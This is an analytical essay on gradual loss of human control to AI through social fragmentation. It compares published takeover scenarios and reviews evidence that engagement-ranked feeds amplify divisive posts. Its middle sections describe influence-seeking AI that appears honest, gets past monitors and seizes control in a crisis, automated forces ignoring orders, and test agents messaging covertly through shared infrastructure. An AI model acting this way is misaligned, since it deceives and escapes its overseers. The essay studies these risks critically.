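# Gradual loss of human control through AI-driven social fragmentation: the argument and the evidence

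## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some AI safety researchers argue that humanity could lose control of its future to AI systems gradually, without any event that people at the time would call a takeover. Loss of control here means that people can no longer steer or reverse the decisions that shape their collective future. The more familiar scenario is that AI systems seize power suddenly. In one of the gradual scenarios, AI systems set people against each other or weaken the ties between them, the divided public fails to agree on limits on AI, and decisions pass to AI systems with little resistance.

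A hypothetical mid-sized democracy, some decades from now, still holds elections on schedule. One AI system drafts its budgets, another predicts which draft will pass, and ministers sign the result. The hospitals and the tax office run better than they used to. Most citizens follow politics through a personal AI assistant, and supporters of the two main parties no longer believe anything that comes from the other side. Twice in fifteen years, a member of parliament proposed that a human official should decide contested benefit claims. Both times, half the country thought the bill was a trick by the other half, and it failed in committee. A new government now wants humans to make these decisions again, but nobody in the ministry knows how. The loss of control has no clear date, because it could be traced to any of a dozen minor administrative reforms.

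*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes politicians who formally make the decisions but rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND policy researcher who has helped to model the erosion of human agency, says in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Homeland Security Newswire) that the change could feel like "a convenience, a relief".

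No author sets out the whole sequence. Kulveit and his co-authors use "gradual disempowerment" for the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses "accumulative existential risk" for many smaller harms that weaken society until some trigger causes irreversible collapse. CBS News brought the general idea to a mass audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, which traces it through jobs, lost skills, the military and democratic government. Jay Chooi, founder of a company that tracks robotics capabilities, told CBS that AI could take over the world simply by doing its job, which is to automate everything.

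### The chain in five links

The version that runs through social division has five links:

1. AI systems raise division between groups or weaken ties between individuals.
2. These effects, each of them small, add up.
3. A divided public cannot agree on limits to AI.
4. Decisions pass to AI systems unnoticed.
5. The change becomes irreversible.

Decisions could pass to AI systems even in a perfectly united society. CBS News gives the example of a hammer manufacturer whose rival buys robots that work all night and cost far less than people. The manufacturer's owner likes his staff, but he must replace them or close. Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies mostly on this kind of pressure on firms and states. They consider the objection that people would notice and stop the process, and answer that the companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to shape policy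 and public opinion.

Social fragmentation is another answer to the same objection, because it explains why people might fail to resist. Evidence about polarisation therefore bears mainly on whether societies could resist, and much less on whether there would be anything to resist. Kulveit and his co-authors raise the possibility that AI could give states an influence over culture that makes it harder for people to coordinate, and that faster cultural change could produce more polarising political narratives.

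It is also easy to overestimate the probability of a chain of this length, because each step can sound plausible by itself. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 17 per cent chance.

### Division and how researchers measure it

Social fragmentation is the weakening of the trust, shared beliefs and personal ties that let people act together. The term covers more than polarisation. For example, a town of isolated people with no strong party loyalties is fragmented, though a survey of political attitudes might show no problem.

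Political scientists distinguish affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of the other political side's supporters, from ideological polarisation, which is the distance between groups' positions on policy. Either can occur without the other, so voters who want nearly the same tax rate may still loathe each other. The distinction matters for limits on AI because affective polarisation can block a law that both sides would otherwise support, since each distrusts the other's proposals. Ideological polarisation is an obstacle only if the disagreement extends to AI, and a country that is bitterly split over immigration may not be split over AI.

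The usual measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Suppose a voter rates her own party's supporters 80 and the other party's supporters 35, a gap of 45 degrees. If she answers 80 and 31 a year later, the gap has grown to 49 because she feels colder towards the other side. If she instead answers 84 and 35, the gap is also 49, but she dislikes her opponents no more than before. A study that reports only the gap does not distinguish between these cases. Wording also matters, because a respondent asked about "the other party" may be thinking of its politicians or of its ordinary supporters.

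A ranking system (or recommender system) is the software that chooses and orders what a user sees in a feed. Many ranking systems predict engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, and put the items with the highest predictions first. Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking system gives content relative to a stated baseline. If 1,000 people would see a post in a chronological feed and 1,300 see it in the ranked one, the ranking amplifies it by 30 per cent. The figure would be different against another baseline, such as a feed that shows only posts from friends, so an amplification figure means very little without its baseline.

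Much of the argument about these systems depends on the difference between a correlation and a randomised experiment. Suppose heavy users of a feed rate the other side ten degrees colder than light users do. The feed may have caused this. But people who already disliked the other side may have sought out a feed full of political fights, or a third factor, such as a strong interest in politics, may have led to both the heavy use and the dislike. In a randomised experiment, researchers use something like a coin toss to decide who gets the feed. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance is the effect of the feed.

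The result is strong, but it covers only those participants during the weeks of the experiment, while most people around them kept using the ordinary feed. Changing everyone's feed for ten years might have a larger effect, because people also influence each other, or a smaller one, because they get used to the change.

### What would count as evidence for each link

The claim that AI systems increase division is the most testable part of the argument. Randomised experiments would support it if they showed that using a ranked feed, a chatbot or an AI companion makes people colder towards the other side, less trusting, or less likely to spend time with friends. Large experiments that find no difference would count against it, as would experiments in which AI systems bring opponents closer together.

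Accumulation is harder to study, since few experiments run for years. It depends on whether an effect persists. If a feed cools its users by two degrees a year and the cooling lasts, they are twenty degrees colder after a decade, but if each year's cooling wears off before the next begins, the total never gets much beyond two. Effects that outlast the exposure and grow with longer use would therefore support the claim, while effects that fade quickly or level off early would count against it.

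If division contributes to a failure to limit AI, more divided countries or legislatures should pass fewer or weaker rules than otherwise similar ones. The clearest evidence against this would be supporters of opposing parties agreeing on limits and getting them. Legislatures might also pass no limits for reasons unrelated to division, such as lobbying by companies or governments' fear of falling behind a rival state, so the absence of limits would not by itself show that division was the cause.

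The claim that decisions pass to AI systems unnoticed has two parts: the transfer happens, and the public doesn't notice it. If officials hardly ever overrode AI recommendations, that would be evidence for the first part. Evidence for the second would have to come from the public, for instance from surveys in which people greatly overestimate how much a human still decides. Open disputes over delegation, followed by a vote, would count against the second part even if the transfer went ahead. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that each act of delegation can be rational even though together they separate formal human authority from effective control. His example is an incident at OpenAI in which around 1,200 AI agents, during cybersecurity evaluations, found ways to exchange messages through shared infrastructure. The incident illustrates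 how reasonable steps can add up to something nobody chose, but the behaviour of software agents under test is weak evidence about what ministries and voters will do.

Irreversibility is the hardest to test, because only the outcome itself could fully prove it. A reader's comment on *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that nobody can tell whether an organisation is able to do something until it tries, and that a first attempt made after the threshold fails. Smaller trials are possible before that point, when institutions try to take a task back from an AI system. Failures would support the link, and successes would count against it. One reason to expect failures is the loss of skill. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a task lose the ability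 to do it, and then depend on the AI systems to repair themselves.

### Who or what does the dividing

The claim also changes with the source of the division. In the most dramatic version, an AI system with aims its makers did not intend stirs up conflict on purpose, because a divided public is easier to bypass. To support this version, researchers would have to show that an AI system pursued division as a means to another goal, not just that a feed made its users angry.

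People can also use AI to divide others. A government or a political campaign might run automated accounts that inflame both sides of a dispute, and Kulveit and colleagues expect "very smart propaganda bots". In this version, it is less clear that AI systems end up in control, because citizens lose influence to the people who run the accounts. This political danger is old, though AI provides better tools for it. It becomes loss of control to AI only if the operators also come to depend on systems they cannot overrule.

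Or division may be an unintended by-product of commercial optimisation. A company trains a ranking system to raise engagement, and the system shows more hostile posts because they hold attention. Kulveit and his co-authors write that the misalignment they describe "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme". This version assumes the least about AI, since it applies even to software that does no planning. It is also the easiest to test, because researchers can change the ranking rule and measure the effect on users.

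Evidence for one version gives little support to the others, and the remedies differ. A company can change what its ranking system optimises, but that would not stop an AI system that divides people in pursuit of its own aims. The versions can also combine. For example, a propagandist's post may spread because the ranking system favours posts that start arguments.

### Fast takeoff and gradual takeover

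AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the growth of AI capabilities from roughly human level to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure its speed as the time between the first near-human-level AI and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one takes years or decades. The "gradual" in gradual takeover refers instead to the rate at which human influence shrinks. The two are easy to confuse because Cotton-Barratt and Ord also offer an alternative end point for takeoff, a world in which AI systems do almost all economically productive work, and this describes the place of humans in the economy.

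"Slow takeoff" can also mean smooth growth, a use that is easily misunderstood. The researcher Paul Christiano popularised this use, and he counted a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that smooth growth may well take less calendar time than a sudden jump, because AI systems help to build their successors throughout. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same feedback. An early AI does 1 per cent of the work of making the next one, later models do 5 or 50 per cent, and each speeds up the work that follows.

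A simple model from the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how quick a "slow" takeoff can be. The model assumes that AI labour substitutes perfectly for human labour and that AI output triples every year, while human output starts at 100. In the year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, total output rises from 200 to 400, the first doubling within a single year. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was just over 1 and total output was about 101, so with a little growth in human output, the economy would already have doubled over those four years. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though the human share of output falls from 99 per cent to about 25 per cent in five years.

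Even that share does not measure influence. Long after machines start doing most of the work, voters and shareholders might still make the important decisions, or they might just approve whatever the machines propose. A takeover could also be gradual even if the takeoff were fast. For example, AI capabilities might shoot past the human level in two years, while ministries, courts and companies take fifteen years to hand over their decisions, one contract at a time. The public might not notice when this handover began or ended.

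The reverse combination has precedents. The same commenter on the disempowerment post points out that European colonialism took several hundred years, but the events that stripped peoples of power were mostly quick and openly hostile. The commenter also raises a real difficulty for the gradual account. Deciding quickly and coherently may be among the main advantages AI systems have over human institutions, so very capable systems with hostile aims might have no reason to spend fifteen years gaining control gradually. Fast growth in capabilities is compatible with a gradual loss of influence, but it also raises the chance that an abrupt takeover comes first, and it leaves people less time to notice either.

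## Published accounts of losing control without a catastrophe

The published accounts of gradual loss of control all leave out the scenario in which an AI system surprises its makers and seizes power. They agree on little else. Only some require AI systems to have aims of their own, and the accounts differ on why people could not regain control. Several end in disaster, so "without a catastrophe" in this section's title describes only how people lose control. The idea is older than today's AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a slow "whimper", in which evolutionary development erodes human potential or even core human values.

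### Measurable targets and influence-seeking systems

Paul Christiano gave the idea its best-known form in *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on LessWrong. He begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. That method doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick signal shows success. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than actual control over resources.

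Machine learning widens the gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the one that scores best. Institutions therefore become much better at hitting measurable targets, but the targets gradually stop reflecting what they were meant to measure. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors still own shares in very profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers only convince them that it has changed.

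In Christiano's account, people at first notice these failures and correct them by choosing better targets or banning particular abuses. As the system grows more complicated, correcting it becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that over to trial and error too, which again needs a measurable target. Christiano doubts that there would be any one point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Populist movements demand reform without knowing what to reform, and a state that does slow down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether the situation is bad at all, with decent arguments on both sides, because most people are getting richer and the loss of influence looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. This disagreement comes from real uncertainty, and nobody has to stir it up.

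Christiano's argument up to this point doesn't require any AI system to have aims of its own. He then adds systems that do. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well because good performance would lead people to give it more responsibility. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which suggests that such systems could be common. But training changes a system a little at a time, so it might learn to do roughly what people want before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively.

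Once such systems existed, they would be hard to remove. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest rewards them for seeming honest. People could build automated monitors to catch these systems, but training would shape the monitors in the same way. Meanwhile, the systems would make themselves useful. There would be occasional failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears, which might serve as warnings. But Christiano points out that if people deal with the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one, which may be what it takes to get a serious response.

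In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems gain more by taking control than by cooperating. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with one automated system failing after another. It might look like any other breakdown of a complicated society, except that afterwards people would have to live with capable systems they could not get rid of.

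He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it. Force still matters in that version, because if every effective army is automated, people have no means of fighting back.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano compared mass delegation to taking on 100 billion employees who are together far more powerful than humanity. He said nobody could reverse the delegation because people would have no other way to get the work done, the employees could stop them, and almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would by then be an AI system opposed to the change. Only the first reason would apply to AI systems with no aims of their own, so the case that delegation is irreversible is much weaker if influence-seeking systems never appear.

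### Automated firms and competition

An economy might also drift away from human needs with no culprit at all. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors instead of one. The main version runs as follows:

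1. Technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that decline to use it fall behind.
2. Heavily automated firms in materials, construction and utilities find it quicker to deal with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
3. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.
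4. Each firm roughly maximises production in its own industry. Its true objective is a large, opaque set of parameters, left over from the training of the early management software.
5. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so auditors have no paper trail to follow. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm under competition law, which looks at consumer welfare.
6. People finally agree that the firms are working against their long-term survival. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and bound up with basic needs.
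7. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

In one of Critch's variants, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate and keep up. The ending stays the same, because competition favours faster production whoever carries out each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, and compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Shutting down one company would likewise do little to stop the production web, so Critch would also try to reduce the competitive pressure.

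In the variant with automated banks, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries loosen their rules too or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find that they could do so only through a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them. Society divides late in the process, between those who live off the system and those who want to close it, and political parties and social media feeds play no part in the division.

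The argument that automation leads to neglect of human needs is weaker than it looks. Suppose one firm's AI systems served its shareholders. The firm would automate as fully as its rivals, trade in the same network and produce about as cheaply, so competition alone would not drive it out. Its owners could then spend their profits on clean water. For the story to end badly, most firms' objectives must already be wrong, or competition must be so strong that firms fail if they spend anything on human needs. Critch's opaque parameters explain the wrong objectives, but competition doesn't explain why firms would fail to correct them.

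The slow version also requires boards, courts, regulators and voters to fail repeatedly over several years. In a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell describe a similar web of firms and write that humans "were not able to collectively agree" on when and how much to slow down. In the quoted passage, competition drives the process, but no cause is given for the failure to agree. Social fragmentation could be the cause, but so could lobbying or simple enjoyment of cheap goods. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to advanced AI and dies out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal estimate, and the production web stories illustrate it but don't provide a way to calculate it.

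### Many small harms and a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (*Philosophical Studies*), Kasirzadeh (2024) objects to the habit of treating existential risks and social harms as separate subjects. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that an existential catastrophe is by nature a single decisive event. Her accumulative hypothesis is that disinformation, surveillance, job losses and similar harms could together produce an existential catastrophe, and that the final trigger could be fairly modest. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but significant in total.

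To explain how small harms could grow so large, she borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. The process has four stages:

1. **Perturbation:** something small goes wrong, for example a software bug in one AI model.
2. **Propagation:** the effects travel along existing connections, as when one trading error sets off a chain of automated responses in a financial market.
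3. **Cascade:** the effects grow as they spread. AI systems build on each other's mistaken outputs, or a disturbance returns to where it began and starts again, stronger.
4. **Transition:** past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly, like glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

Kasirzadeh applies these stages to the economy, politics and the military, which affect each other. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions with each cycle. She allows for partial recoveries along the way. In her scenario, different kinds of AI each damage a different part of society, and the damage adds up where the parts connect, whereas in the abrupt scenario a superintelligent system would affect everything at once.

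She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants and AI-driven feeds play on people's prejudices and group identities, and fabricated evidence is so common that reasoned public debate is almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc. The figures are fictional, and she doesn't present them as forecasts.

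Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. Years of AI-generated propaganda have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Everyone living through this would notice it, so only the build-up is hidden, and only partly. People in a society that has lost that many jobs know it is in trouble, but they could plausibly overlook how its troubles connect and how little it would take to trigger them all.

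Social fragmentation has a larger role here than in any of the other accounts. AI systems help to cause it, and it makes the disaster worse by preventing repair after the blackouts. In the five-link chain, fragmentation comes earlier and prevents people from agreeing on limits to AI. The outcome also differs, because although people in Kasirzadeh's 2040 can no longer steer their future, which is loss of control in the sense used here, no AI system is steering it either.

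Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports the propagation stage of the argument, but it is much weaker evidence for irreversibility, since economies and supply chains recovered. Connections can also help recovery, for example when an undamaged country sends food and engineers to a damaged one.

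She answers critics who find the model too complex to predict anything by saying that reality is complex too, and that the model shows what to monitor. This is reasonable as a research programme, and she proposes developing it with computer simulations, but for now the hypothesis is hard to test. She leaves locating the thresholds to other work, and until someone can say roughly where they are, it is unclear whether a stable society is far from one or just short of it.

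### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and his co-authors published their argument in January 2025, and a version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six main claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
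2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts, and also because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

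The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it does what people want. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate actions such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people, and is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen an economy or a state without it. Consumers can reliably buy coffee largely because they have money, and they have money mainly because someone needs their work. In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. States likewise depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that knows this has to be careful about the orders it gives.

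The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which gets much of its revenue from oil or similar sources. Such governments need their taxpayers less, and political scientists have long argued that this makes them less accountable to their citizens. Rentier states still need people as soldiers and clerks, so a state that could automate these jobs would depend on its citizens even less. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped create them, at least for some decades.

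The authors argue that when a healthy institution rescues a failing one, it may only move the problem. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits, people have an income again, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them.

In a mild version of this outcome, people would be comfortable but have little say. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing but who have little influence within modern states. In a severe version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people could not afford basic goods even though the economy was rich.

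#### Culture and coordination

The chapter on culture comes closest to social fragmentation. It treats ideas, customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now they have all needed human carriers, so an ideology that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited the damage. AI systems that create, select and pass on cultural material would weaken that limit.

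Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to speed up cultural change. They expect these systems to find and exploit psychological weaknesses faster than earlier technology did, and to refine conspiracy theories and polarising political narratives until they spread very well. Customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests could give way to more immediately appealing alternatives. People would also have too little time to develop cultural "antibodies", the wariness that societies slowly learned in response to spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. On this account, the speed could do harm even if the AI systems' only goal were to please people.

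The authors give a modest example of machine-assisted cultural evolution. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat encountered a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. They posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, would then slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The authors accept that Sydney did little harm. The case shows that a pattern can spread partly through machines, but it is not evidence about whether such patterns turn people against each other.

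Weaker coordination among people is one contributing step in the larger argument. It would "further" reduce their ability to resist, much of which they would already have lost when the economy and the state stopped needing them. A strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the workers, and a state with automated police may be able to predict unrest and stop it early.

The six claims therefore don't depend on polarisation. If employers, treasuries and armies no longer needed the public, a united public would be only somewhat better placed than a divided one. But if AI never replaced people in most of their roles, the third claim would not apply and the conclusion would lose its main support. The authors think the loss of control would be permanent because people would also lose the means to correct it. They think intervention is possible today, but say that nobody has a concrete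 and plausible plan for it.

### Dependence on an AI that means well

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most tasks, that truly acts in humanity's best interests. He argues that people would still lose control because it would make less and less sense to decide anything for themselves. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian power over someone it considers unable to manage their own affairs. For example, a self-driving car with an AGI might refuse to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night, and it might well be right about the risk.

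The argument assumes that nothing can compensate for the loss of autonomy, that AI will surpass people at a wide range of tasks, that people will hand over decisions as it does, and that institutions will then come to resist human decision-making. The first assumption is ethical, and readers who would trade some autonomy for better health may reject it. Krook calls the decline irrevocable because people lose skills they no longer practise. Yet his main example is Britney Spears, whose conservatorship ended after 13 years. A court could release her because it had authority over her guardian. People under an AGI would have no such court, so the analogy supports him better on the lack of a higher authority than on the loss of skills. Fragmentation is marginal to the argument. Krook mentions people "detached from other people", but as a result of dependence on AI rather than a cause of it.

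### Feeds as a present-day example

The accounts so far mostly concern AI systems that don't exist yet. Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari have both argued that much simpler systems already affect society in a similar way. Russell makes this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), which Kulveit and his co-authors cite in support of their fourth claim. A feed algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them by learning what a user likes, or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm may push users towards such views even though nobody intended it to.

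Harari applies a related idea to a whole country in *Nexus* (2024). He argues that Facebook's algorithms, built to increase engagement, promoted hateful posts about the Rohingya minority in Myanmar because outrage held people's attention, and that this contributed to the mass violence of 2016 and 2017. He considers the algorithms more than a passive channel like a printing press because they selected what to spread.

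Neither claim requires an AI system that seeks power. Russell's does require an algorithm that is rewarded for the effect of today's posts on next month's clicks, because one that only predicts the next click is not rewarded for changing people. Whether real ranking systems work this way is an empirical question. Both men describe how AI might divide people, the first step in the argument, but neither shows that a divided public then loses control to AI.

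### How the accounts compare

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, mixes two of these accounts. Chin describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many interacting agents and feedback loops, whereas sudden loss comes from a single AI system that follows a fairly direct path. The definition of gradual loss uses Kasirzadeh's idea of small disruptions that build up to a critical event, but the step-by-step pathway follows Kulveit et al., in which AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. That pathway includes neither a critical event nor social fragmentation.

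Chin's historical parallel is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which came after traders had spent years moving to automated high-speed systems. In less than half an hour, American share indices plunged, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, and then rebounded. The crash is a good small-scale example of Kasirzadeh's pattern, in which a slow build-up ends in a sudden and obvious failure. It fits gradual disempowerment less well, and because the market recovered the same day, it is not a precedent for a permanent loss of control.

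The table treats the two halves of Christiano's story separately, because they give different answers.

| Account | Does it need AI systems with aims of their own? | Does it end in a visible event? | What part does fragmentation play? | What makes the loss permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: measurable targets | No | No | Small. People disagree about whether anything is wrong, and reform movements lack direction. | Attempts at correction also rely on AI systems that pursue measurable targets. |
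| Christiano: influence-seeking systems | Yes | Probably, as a cascade of failures, though a bloodless version is possible | Small. A war between states might be the trigger. | People cannot remove the systems afterwards. |
| Critch | No | No single event, but humanity slowly dies out | Small. Countries compete to offer looser rules, and a shutdown would mean civil war. | The firms are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. |
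| Kasirzadeh | No | Yes: blackouts, economic collapse and war | Large. Distrust prevents people from restoring order. | Too many connected systems fail at once for society to recover. |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | Contributing. People find it harder to organise resistance. | People lose the economic, political and military leverage they would need to regain control. |
| Krook | No. The AI serves human interests. | No | Marginal. Isolation is a by-product of dependence. | People lose the skill of deciding, and institutions come to prefer AI decisions. |

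## How feed ranking amplifies divisive content

Russell and Harari both blame software that chooses posts by how much engagement they are likely to get. Its goal doesn't include promoting politics or hostility, so if hostile posts do well, it must be because of how people respond to them and how the software counts those responses. Twitter, now called X, is the best-studied case because researchers have been able to compare its ranked feed with a chronological one.

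### How a post gets its place

When someone opens a feed, a typical ranking system goes through these steps:

1. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
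4. It puts the posts in order, highest score first.
5. It records what the user does, and the model learns from the record.

The third step amounts to a short formula:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

In April 2023, Twitter's feed ranking took ten kinds of engagement into account, including retweets, replies and spending at least two minutes on a tweet, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

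Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. Post A is a photograph of a new playground. The model gives it a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25. Post B claims that people who vote for the other party don't care about children. It has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 15 = 0.65 and ranks above post A. If only likes counted, post A would rank higher, by 0.10 to 0.05. Post B ranks higher whenever a comment has more than about 1.7 times the weight of a like.

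The formula gives an angry comment the same weight as a grateful one. Putting weight on comments may have seemed a sensible way to encourage conversation.

The last step can strengthen the pattern. Replies to post B raise the model's estimates for similar posts, and authors who notice which posts get replies may write more posts like those. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter, found that posts about the opposing political side drew more engagement. The finding is correlational and doesn't separate the effect of people's own tastes from the effect of the extra exposure that ranking gave those posts.

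### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", meaning conversation, especially between friends and family, instead of passive viewing. The Wall Street Journal described the scoring in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), using internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30.

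Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were posting more outrage because it now reached more people. One party in Poland told the company that the change in ranking had led it to raise the negative share of its posts from about half to 80 per cent. The Washington Post reported in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021) that Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and violent content and were just as active as before.

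The case shows that ranking weights affect what people write as well as what they see, which comparing two feeds at one moment would miss. It is much weaker evidence of how much the change divided people, because the party's figure is its own estimate and there was no similar country that kept the old ranking for comparison. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

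### Audits of Twitter and X

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of its users on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They looked at tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. They measured amplification relative to the chronological feed, so 100 per cent meant double the reach.

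In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 per cent and the Liberals by 43 per cent. But it generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, which counts against the popular idea that ranking favours extremes. The results for American news depended on which media ratings were used. Partisan outlets got more amplification than centrist ones under one set, while outlets on the partisan left got the least under another.

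Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effect of ranking, because users on the chronological feed also saw posts that other people had found through the ranked one. A bigger problem for the question of division is that a party's political position is a weak indicator of how hostile its posts are, since moderate politicians can write vicious tweets and radical ones can post routine notices about public meetings.

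To measure hostility directly, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

Ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets also showed more animosity towards the other political side (0.24 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about that side (0.17), though slightly better about their own.

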